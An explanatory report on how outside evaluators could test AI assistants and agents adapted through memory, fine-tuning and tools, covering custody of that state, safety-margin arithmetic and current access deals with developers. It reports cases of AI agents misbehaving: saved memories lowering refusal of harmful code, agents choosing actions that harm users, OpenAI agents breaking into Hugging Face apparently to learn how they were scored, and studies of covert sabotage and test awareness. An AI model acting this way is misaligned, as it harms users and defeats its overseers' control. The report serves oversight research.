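# Outside Testing of AI Systems That Have Adapted to Their Users: Access, Law and Dependence on the Developer

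## What is an adapted AI instance, and who holds it?

An adapted AI instance is an AI model together with everything added to it through use: further training on a customer's data, saved memories, files, standing instructions and connections to other software. The model as its developer trained and released it is the base model, and the additions are the adapted state. Two people who sign up for the same chat assistant on the same day start with the same base model. A year later, one may have an assistant that draws on hundreds of conversations about a divorce and a house sale, while the other's is still close to what the company released.

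Developers and outside testers do most of their work on a model around the time of its release, before any adapted state exists. People and companies therefore come to rely on a system that nobody but its user has tried. Whether anyone else could try it depends first on who stores each piece of the adapted state and who holds the keys to read it.

### What use adds to a model

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Most adaptation happens when software fetches saved text and adds it to the model's input with the user's request, so the same weights produce a different answer.

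Fine-tuning is the exception. It trains the model further on a customer's examples, which changes the weights or adds a small set of new ones. A popular, efficient method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each large weight matrix W unchanged and learns two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added as a correction: W′ = W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. That pair, called the adapter, takes little space to store for each customer but is useless by itself. It was trained to correct one particular W, so adding it to the next version's weights produces a model that nobody designed.

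To rebuild a fine-tuned instance, a tester needs the adapter and the exact base model version, but developers retire versions. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the model identifiers that OpenAI had scheduled to stop working that day, six of which cover fine-tuned models. After such a date, even a fully cooperative customer may have no working model to show a tester. Only OpenAI could restore the model, if it has kept the old weights.

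A memory store is saved text or data from earlier use that software feeds back to the model in later sessions. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, describes how memory has changed in ChatGPT, the company's assistant. The first version, in April 2024, saved a note when the user asked for one or gave some other strong cue. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes its own account of the user. The 2026 version also revises that account as time passes, so that a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. A tester's copy of the store can therefore go out of date even when the user is not using ChatGPT.

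The user cannot hand over the whole store either. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, library files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible inputs, and says that the summary shown to the user may leave things out. ChatGPT does not use all of this for every answer, because software first selects what looks relevant. A faithful rebuild needs the stored memory, the material behind it and the selection software, which never leaves OpenAI.

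A company that wants answers from its own manuals or contracts can have software retrieve passages from them, without changing the model's weights. The software cuts the documents into passages, and a second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These lists are stored in an index, often called a vector store. The software turns each question into a similar list and pastes the passages with the closest lists into the prompt. A tester would need the documents, the index and the settings, such as how many passages to include. A different small model may retrieve different passages for the same question.

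Skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent (a model that uses tools to act over many steps) loads when a task needs them. Standing instructions are text added before every request. Both are ordinary files that are easy to copy if someone still has them. Some skills run in a hosted container, a temporary, isolated computer run by the developer, and OpenAI discards the container's files when it expires. Agents can also write and edit these files as they work, so a tester has to ask for the version from the relevant date.

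Connected tools are the hardest part to reproduce. The instance may store little more than an address and a permission, such as the right to read one mailbox and write to one calendar, while the contents are held on someone else's system. Many of these links follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services, and OpenAI treats the servers at the other end as third parties with their own retention policies. A tester can connect the live accounts, but the test will then read real mail and might send some. The alternative is to build imitation accounts, which means testing an instance that differs somewhat from the user's.

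The system also includes software that most users never see, namely the developer's instructions to the model, the code that chooses memories, the permission rules, and the filters that block certain actions. A tester who leaves these out is testing a different system, even if the other components are right.

In *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) argue that checking a system's parts one at a time does not work for privacy. In one of their examples, a calendar entry, an earlier conversation and a later recommendation each look harmless but together show that the user is having medical treatment, so every component could pass its own check. They want auditors to follow long histories of interaction and inspect the data that moves between components as well as the final answers. This is a position paper with no experiment, and it covers leaks of personal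 information, not dangerous behaviour. Its reasoning still seems to apply to behaviour, since what an agent does also depends on the combination of model, memory and tools.

### Dots

OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September 2026, combine nearly all of these kinds of state in one product. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents" that keep working between conversations on goals their owners set. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT memory, so for anyone who has used ChatGPT for a while, the dot is already adapted on its first day.

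OpenAI's Dots, which are always-on agents, accumulate state quickly. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that they run on the model GPT-6 Astra and that each has its own cloud computer. They can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins and, with permission, the owner's laptop. They adjust to the owner's feedback, and context follows them from ChatGPT into workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams. A dot with no task looks for ways to help, but its app connections are read-only during that time. OpenAI has also previewed specialist dots, which belong to an employer and have their own identity and credentials for a single job such as invoice processing.

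OpenAI's 2025 product ChatGPT agent also worked on a hosted virtual computer, but OpenAI launched it with memory disabled, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents. Dots have memory from the start, and there will soon be many of them. OpenAI is extending them to Plus subscribers worldwide and switching them on by default for Enterprise customers, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* of 2 December 2026.

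To rebuild a particular dot as it was at a given time, a tester would need its memory, the disk of its cloud computer, the owner's feedback and rules, its app connections and whatever the apps held at that time, the right version of GPT-6 Astra, and the safeguards. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts, and Riley mentions a monitoring system that can pause or stop an agent. A test without those safeguards would measure what the model attempts, which may be a good deal worse than what the dot can actually do.

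### Four cases of custody

Who holds an adapted AI instance depends on how people buy and set up the system. Most arrangements fall into four cases.

**Case A is a consumer assistant whose developer stores the memory**, such as ChatGPT with memory turned on, or a personal dot. Chats, memories and files are all on the developer's servers, but not in one place. For instance, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not delete a separately saved file. The developer could combine these records, but the user can see only some of them. The mail and calendars that the assistant reads remain with the firms that run those services.

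**Case B is a company's fine-tuned model that the developer hosts.** For example, an insurer might upload ten years of claims letters for the developer to train a model on. The insurer receives a model name to call, but not the weights. OpenAI keeps the uploaded files and the training jobs until the customer deletes them. The developer can therefore run the fine-tuned model at any time, but it does not have the insurer's application, which includes the claims database and the rules about who approves what.

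OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. No new training jobs will be possible from 6 January 2027. Businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud service Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, according to the software company Tessl. Because Amazon runs Bedrock, a tester might also have to ask Amazon for permission.

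**Case C is an agent that works under zero data retention (ZDR) and keeps its memory in the customer's own encrypted database.** Under ZDR, the provider processes a customer's data in real time and discards it immediately (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*). If the customer is a bank, for example, the bank's software decrypts the relevant memories for each request and adds them to the prompt. The developer's model produces a response, and the bank's software writes anything worth keeping back into the database. Apart from short-lived caches, the developer's machines handle the text only while the request runs.

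The bank has little choice about keeping the memory itself. OpenAI marks its stored conversations, vector stores, files and fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for ZDR, and may keep data in them even for customers who have ZDR switched on. A customer who wants both memory and ZDR therefore has to store the memory itself. The bank then holds only the instance's state and the developer holds only the model, and the two are combined for a few seconds at a time.

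**Case D is an agent on a user's own computer that uses an open-weight model or an outside memory service.** An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and an outside memory service is a separate company that stores and searches an agent's memories. The software developer Reece (2026) notes that the agents Codex and OpenClaw update their memory in Markdown files, a simple text format, and finds this fairly transparent. Giving a tester these files is as easy as copying a folder. With an open-weight model, the user can also fine-tune at home, and no company has to know that the instance exists. Codex normally calls OpenAI's hosted models, so it falls between Case C and Case D.

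| Case | Where the state sits | Who holds the keys | Who could rebuild the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: consumer assistant | The developer's servers, plus whatever is in connected apps | The developer; app providers for their own data | The developer, if the user lets it into the apps |
| B: hosted fine-tuned model | Weights and training files with the developer; the application usually with the customer | The developer for the weights, unless the customer manages the keys; the customer for its own systems | The developer for the model; developer and customer together for the whole application |
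| C: ZDR agent with outside memory | The customer's encrypted database | The customer | The customer, as long as the developer still serves the same base model |
| D: agent on the user's computer | Files on the user's disk, or the memory service's servers | The user, or the memory service | The user alone if model and files are local; otherwise the user with the memory service |

The last column covers only whether these parties are able to pass the instance to somebody else, not whether the law or a contract would let them.

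### What an outside evaluator would test

An outside evaluator is a government testing body or an independent organisation that tests a model it did not build. The government bodies include Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which took that name in 2025. The independent organisations include METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research in London, which looks for deception in models. An outside evaluator holds no state or keys in any of the four cases, so it has to get the instance from someone who holds them. How much of it the evaluator needs depends on the kind of test.

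Capability tests measure the best performance a system can reach when the evaluator uses better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. Propensity tests measure what a system tends to do without that effort. The evaluator sets up an ordinary situation and counts how often the system does something it should not.

One early user Riley mentions had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. A capability test on that dot might check whether it could send a false invoice and hide it from him if instructed to. A propensity test would measure how often it sends a genuine invoice without waiting for his approval, given his memory store, his rules and his backlog of work.

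A rough substitute may be enough to test capability. The evaluator can give the base model similar tools and documents, try hard to elicit the capability, and add a safety margin for whatever the substitute lacks. Case B is harder, because nobody can imitate weights trained on ten years of private letters without having the letters. Propensity depends more on the details of the instance. A single line in the memory store about the owner hating to be asked to confirm things might shift the rate, and a tester who made up a typical user would have no reason to include it.

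Propensity tests also need many runs. If a system misbehaves with probability p on each run, the chance of catching it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-thousand behaviour, the evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Each run has to start from the same saved state, because an instance that writes to its own memory has changed slightly by the second run. The evaluator therefore needs a copy that it can reset. A login to the live system does not provide one, and test runs there would also send real invoices. In Case A only the developer could make the copy, while in Case D the user could make it by duplicating a folder.

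Those 3,000 runs would also give the evaluator a fairly full picture of the owner, even without opening the memory store. Someone who repeatedly questions a personalised assistant and compares the answers can piece together facts that no single answer reveals, which Salha-Galvan and Xu call compositional leakage.

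## Is testing the base model with a safety margin enough?

Thorough testing of a private instance reveals a great deal about its owner, so it matters whether such testing is necessary. It may not be if the developer tests its base model rigorously and releases it only when the results fall well short of dangerous. In that case, what users add may never be enough to make an instance dangerous, and their memory stores could stay private.

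Most developers' safety policies already follow part of this reasoning. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they set capability thresholds, levels of ability that would pose a severe risk without new protections, and compare test results with those thresholds.

### The argument in numbers

Let C be the capability that testers measure in the base model, G the largest gain that adaptation could bring before the next test, and T the danger threshold. The developer can leave adapted instances alone as long as

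C + G < T

The safety margin is the gap T − C, and it has to be bigger than G.

Suppose testers have 100 hacking tasks, and experts would consider a model dangerous if it could solve 60. With a plain prompt, the model solves 25. The testers then give it tools, let it retry and fine-tune it on similar tasks, and it solves 38. They estimate that nothing users do in the next six months will raise that score by more than 12. By that estimate, no instance could score above 50, which is 10 below the threshold, so the developer can release the model without testing any instances.

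The sum is valid only if the allowance is measured from the same test score it is added to. Users could gain up to 25 tasks over the plain score of 25, because they can also find the 13 that the testers found. A developer that ran only the plain test but kept the allowance of 12 would expect no instance to score above 37, although some could reach 50.

Subtracting scores also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. *CRAB-H* (2026), a certification scheme for healthcare robots, avoids subtraction because its scores are only rankings. The hacking tasks have the same problem. Going from 38 to 43 might take only a longer time limit, while going from 55 to 60 might require the model to discover a new kind of flaw. CRAB-H also does not let a surplus in one ability make up for a shortfall in another, so good navigation cannot make up for failing to notice a patient falling. Each danger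 from an AI model similarly needs its own margin.

In practice, many thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for developers to make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The formula is therefore mainly a guide to what the developer's judgement has to cover.

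The argument has three premises. Testing must be strong enough that C already includes most of what users could add. Whatever the testers miss must stay within a known limit until the next test. The reasoning must hold for what an instance tends to do as well as for what it can do.

### Do testers already add what users add?

Developers have promised extensive elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Signatories commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art, using methods such as fine-tuning and the use of tools. Their tests must match the skill of likely misusers and the model's expected use,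 including in products the developer is planning. For OpenAI's dots, that would seem to mean testing GPT-6 Astra with a memory store and connected apps.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar aim. Google's testers try to add suitable tools, computing time and other enhancements so that they assess both the bare model and the systems people will probably build with it.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, cites a 2024 METR result in which the choice of elicitation method changed scores on some agentic tasks much more than the choice of model version did. This supports the case for testing only base models, because a good team can capture gains larger than the step from one version to the next. But it also means that a team that overlooks a technique could underestimate the model by more than that step.

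Teams do overlook techniques. Anthropic (2026) admits in the October 2024 entry of its public policy history that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought a serious underestimate unlikely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the methods reported for eight developers' models with the Code's requirements. Its entries include flexible limits on text length in hacking tests and scores counted over five attempts in weapons tests, neither of which resembles a year of accumulated memory.

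Google's framework also acknowledges that other people may put far more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. Google responds by making its tests conservative.

Users also have private material that no testing team can get. For the insurer in Case B, this hardly affects the most severe risks, since ten years of claims letters will not teach a model to attack a power grid. It would matter much more if a security company fine-tuned the same model on its archive of unpublished software flaws. In Case C, the memory store of the bank's agent might describe the bank's network. That would make the agent much better at hacking the bank without improving its general hacking skill, so a test of general skill would miss the change.

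The premise probably holds for most instances. It is weakest for a few that belong to specialists, who may have better reasons than most people to keep testers out.

### How much can an instance change between tests?

Under the Code, the safety margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, inadequate elicitation, and people getting around safeguards. Signatories describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the conditions that would invalidate their reasons for accepting the risk. The Code gives no figure and requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk.

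Signatories commit to updating the report if further training, new tools or more computing time materially changes what a model can do, or if its use in products changes materially. A developer that makes such a change on purpose has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For their most capable models, signatories also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed.

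A developer that gives all its users a new memory system has changed its product, and these rules seem to require it to reassess the risk. It is much less clear whether one user's growing memory store counts as such a change. The Code defines "model" to cover the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few safeguards and those in wide use. One customer's fine-tuned model may be none of these. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise applies the company's risk process to "covered models". Signatories to the Code also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can depend on time or on the tools a model has. A developer could choose a year's worth of saved memory as a trigger point, but the Code does not require this.

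Google's framework comes closest to the formula. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. It calls the gap a safety buffer and can adjust it if progress speeds up, but its explanation of the method doesn't give the buffer's size. To decide whether a later version needs a full assessment, Google checks for capability changes after each round of post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. A customer's memory store can grow for a year without any post-training, and so without triggering this check. Google also monitors its models after release, which may catch some of the change.

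*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed a policy with almost the same wording about a buffer, and scored it 25% on explaining how it accounted for enhancements made after training. The reviewers wanted to know which enhancements the developer had used and how it had forecast later ones. They added that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have more room for such gains because more computing time often improves their results. For these models, G depends partly on how much a user is willing to spend.

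An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", an allowance for growth in the resources behind its models. In October 2024 the company reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not give confident predictions. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. In the same update it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

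Those estimates concern larger models, and a year of saved chats probably changes a model's abilities much less than a sixfold increase in resources would. But G is still a forecast, and forecasts need to be checked against past cases. Anthropic could compare its forecasts with its own earlier models, but checking a forecast about adapted instances requires measuring some of them.

### Memory can change what an agent refuses to do

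Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether an agent could become less safe through its own experience, without anyone attacking it. They built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and ran it for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The agent saved summaries of the strategies it had used. The researchers then sent it requests for harmful code, with and without these summaries in its prompt.

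| | Without memory | After three rounds of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining quarter of cases after the three rounds, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The saved strategies raised the rate to 34 times its starting level, although the model's weights stayed the same. A developer that measured the 0.6% and set its limit at 5%, about eight times the measured rate, would have thought it had a comfortable margin, but the increase would have exceeded it.

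In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history recorded earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had worked well before but harmed the user or the business. In one example, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Gemini 2.5 Pro made such choices most often and GPT-5 least.

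Fine-tuning can have similar effects. Shao and colleagues also studied models that set themselves coding problems and trained on their own solutions. All of them became less safe on the study's benchmarks, and repeated tests over 200 training steps showed a gradual decline. An agent trained to operate a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. The team distinguishes these results from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 by deliberately fine-tuning models on insecure code. Those models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. For the insurer in Case B, this suggests that reading the training letters may not be enough to predict how the model will behave.

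These experiments have limits. The main memory result comes from one agent on one model, and it compares a prompt containing saved strategies with a prompt containing none, so the longer prompt may have caused the change rather than the strategies themselves. The researchers wrote the 40 histories by hand, and real users' histories may be less tempting, although simulating whole conversations gave similar results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both one of the judges and one of the models tested, though a human also judged the answers. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the effect on GPT-6 Astra could be much smaller. A product may also have outside checks, like the one OpenAI runs before a dot acts, that would stop some of these actions.

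Even so, a margin is much harder to set for tendencies than for abilities, which makes the premise about tendencies the weakest of the three. To find the most a model can do, testers keep adding help until its score stops rising. They have no similar way to find the worst memory store, because the same store might make an agent careless with invoices and more cautious about medical advice.

### What if the model is already over the threshold?

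Defenders of base-model testing can reply that tendencies hardly matter if the model lacks the ability. An agent that cannot break into a power company's network will not do so, whatever its memory store contains. This is a good reply for severe risks as long as the safety margin exists.

For hacking, at least one developer no longer has that margin. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Dots run on this model.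 In the formula, C is now at or above T, which leaves no room for G, so safety depends on the safeguards.

Other margins are getting harder to demonstrate. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. In its current policy, Anthropic also expects that its argument for safety against sabotage by AI systems can at first rely heavily on what the models are unable to do, but will later probably need some mix of monitoring, restrictions and evidence that the models lack the tendency to deceive people.

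The defenders have a better reply, which is to assume the worst about the model's tendencies. A developer can test its filters and monitors on a version of the model that refuses almost nothing, and the Code already requires developers to give their testing teams the version with the fewest safety measures. If the safeguards still prevent the harm, no memory store can make things much worse by making the model more willing. This test requires no private data. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. This kind of protection is therefore expensive, but it does not depend on knowing what each user has saved.

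The reply works best for harms that a filter can recognise, such as attack code or instructions for making a weapon. It works much less well for an agent that has learned to give unnecessary refunds, because each refund looks normal and only the business can tell that it was wrong. It also fails for the user in Case D who runs an open-weight model at home without a developer's filter.

Anthropic's Risk Report claims that the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low, and that such misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside Anthropic. It acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A long memory store is one context where a hidden problem might appear, and ordinary tests before release would not include it.

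### How many real instances would calibration take?

Neither side can estimate G from the base model alone. Testers can build imitation instances, but they need some real ones to check whether the imitations are realistic. The number needed could be small. If testers pick 59 instances at random and none gains more than 12 tasks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all instances do, because if 5% did, the chance of missing them all would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If none of 299 randomly chosen instances gains more than 12 tasks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all instances do.

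A few hundred consenting owners is a small number for a product with millions of users, and testers need only one score from each instance. On this view, routine access to everyone's instances would be a large intrusion and add very little knowledge. But the sample would have to be random, and people who volunteer may differ from people who do not.

Opponents can point out that 1% of a million instances is 10,000. Showing that fewer than one in a million exceed the limit would take a random sample of about three million, more instances than exist in this example. Testers with a smaller sample have to assume something about how the gains are distributed. If the gains follow a bell curve with an average of 4 tasks and a standard deviation of 2, then about 32 instances in a million gain more than 12 tasks. The chance that any of the million gains the 22 needed to reach the danger threshold is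 negligible.

If a few specialists have instances quite unlike the rest, a sample of 299 will probably include none of those instances, and the bell curve will be wrong about the cases that matter. The estimate also goes out of date, because a gain measured on one base model may not apply to the next, or to the same model after the developer redesigns its memory.

A safety margin therefore seems adequate for general abilities that are still well below a threshold, as long as the developer or an outside evaluator checks it against a modest sample of real instances at each major change. It is not adequate for everyday tendencies or for rare instances built on unusual private material. The case for routine access to every user's assistant is weak, but some access is necessary.

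### Four purposes of access

Outside evaluators could want access to adapted instances for four purposes, which differ in how many instances they involve and whose.

Calibrating the safety margin takes a random sample of dozens or hundreds of adapted instances, with a new sample drawn whenever the model or its memory system changes. The evaluator needs only the difference between each instance's score and the base model's, which it could receive without reading any stored text. It does not need to know who owns the instances.

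A random sample is likely to miss the few instances that are far more capable, or far less safe, than the rest. Finding them requires screening a large share of all instances for signs such as very heavy computing use or unusual training data, then examining a handful closely. Consent alone will not be enough, because the owner of a dangerous instance is unlikely to volunteer it.

An incident investigation usually concerns one particular instance as it was when the harm occurred, so a random sample or an imitation is not enough. Investigators have to act quickly because the memory store keeps changing, temporary files disappear and the developer may retire the model. Under the Code, signatories' reports on serious incidents include an analysis of the causes, including the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs that contributed to those outputs. For an adapted instance, the inputs may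 include months of saved memory. The owner might be the victim, the person responsible or both, and may not want to hand that memory over.

Checking a developer's claim, such as that memory leaves refusal rates unchanged, could take about as many instances as calibration does. But the evaluator has to choose the instances, or at least control how the developer chooses them. Otherwise the developer could supply only instances with short, uneventful histories. The evaluator also needs the individual results, because an average can hide a few instances that behave very badly.

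## What access do outside evaluators get today?

An outside evaluator who wants a few hundred real instances to calibrate a safety margin usually has to ask the developer for them. The developer decides which models the evaluator sees, for how long, and how much of the results the public can read. The European Commission has compulsory powers under the AI Act, but most testing today is voluntary. The agreements that developers and evaluators have described in public cover base models, the developers' own safety tests, and agents that the developers' staff use at work. None covers a customer's fine-tuned model or an assistant that holds a user's memories.

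### Tests before release

Government testing in the United States and Britain began with voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give its AI safety institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also works with developers. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests, run with Anthropic, that place a model in a simulated setting where it helps an AI company's staff with safety research. Because the setting is simulated, the testers don't need anyone's private data.

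Independent groups work in much the same way. In September 2026 METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Two months earlier, according to *Scheming research*, Apollo Research had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. Apollo compared the model with checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out its terms for outside testing. By default, testers get models that are public or ready for release, and OpenAI gives more access when it thinks a test requires it. It has given testers in cybersecurity and biology versions with fewer safeguards, and has let some groups read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. The document includes contract excerpts that require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. The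 contracts' definition of confidential information includes an unreleased model's outputs and anything testers learn about OpenAI's customers.

METR took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which each participating company shared its most capable internal models and information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR was assessing whole companies, so it did not have to wait for a product launch. It still needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public facts.

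Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted more access than this. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester with only the finished model cannot see. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Apollo argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development.

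### How deep does the access go?

In January 2026 Jacob Charnock and colleagues published a taxonomy of three access levels for outside evaluators, based on access to the model and information about it. At the first level, evaluators have black-box access: they send prompts and read the answers, and know little else about the model. At the second, they have grey-box access, which gives them a partial view of the model's workings, and substantial information. At the third, they have white-box access to the model's internals and comprehensive information.

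Most testing before release seems to be at the first level, or between the first and second when the developer also supplies raw reasoning or a version without safeguards. METR's early-2026 exercise was closer to the second level. Some newer arrangements inside developers' offices approach the third level in one respect but not others. For example, an evaluator might read training records that no outsider has seen before but have no access to the weights.

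This scale measures how much of the developer's model an evaluator can inspect. An evaluator with complete white-box access to GPT-6 Astra could still know nothing about what any owner has added to a dot.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nearly everything an investigator would need to explain the agents' behaviour, including the logs and the models, belonged to OpenAI.

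METR's investigation shows how much an outside group can depend on the company it is investigating. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven agreed questions. They read thousands of logs and used laptops supplied by OpenAI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). They could not query the main model involved, so they could study what the agents had done but not rerun the situation with one detail changed to find the cause. OpenAI could also redact the report.

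The work was still worth doing, because it gave the public a more specific independent account than it would otherwise have had. METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. But the researchers had at most 18 person-days, and readers have to trust that the seven questions were the right ones.

This was also an easy case in one way, because OpenAI could consent for everyone on its side whose systems the logs came from. If a customer's dot had caused the harm, the logs might have contained the owner's mail and memories, and OpenAI's permission might not have been enough.

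### Embedded assessors at Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works on a developer's premises and in its systems under an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such arrangements in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access".

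METR's team has six members, with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data and details of model architecture, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. IT之家 reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees.

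Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous because METR works under an agreement, without the legal authority that bank examiners have.

In another project at Anthropic, a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and its report was redacted.

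METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but cannot judge whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions.

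Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture's staff will test models and safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

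### OpenAI's four pilots

Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo published about the scopes of the assessments.

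| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through interpretability, the analysis of what happens inside a model | Model internals |
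| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts |

The terms of access vary, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete set. Transluce's staff have six weeks on site, starting in early December. OpenAI approves each person beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no fee, though OpenAI pays for computing and supplies the devices and workspace. If Transluce wants more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will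 publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

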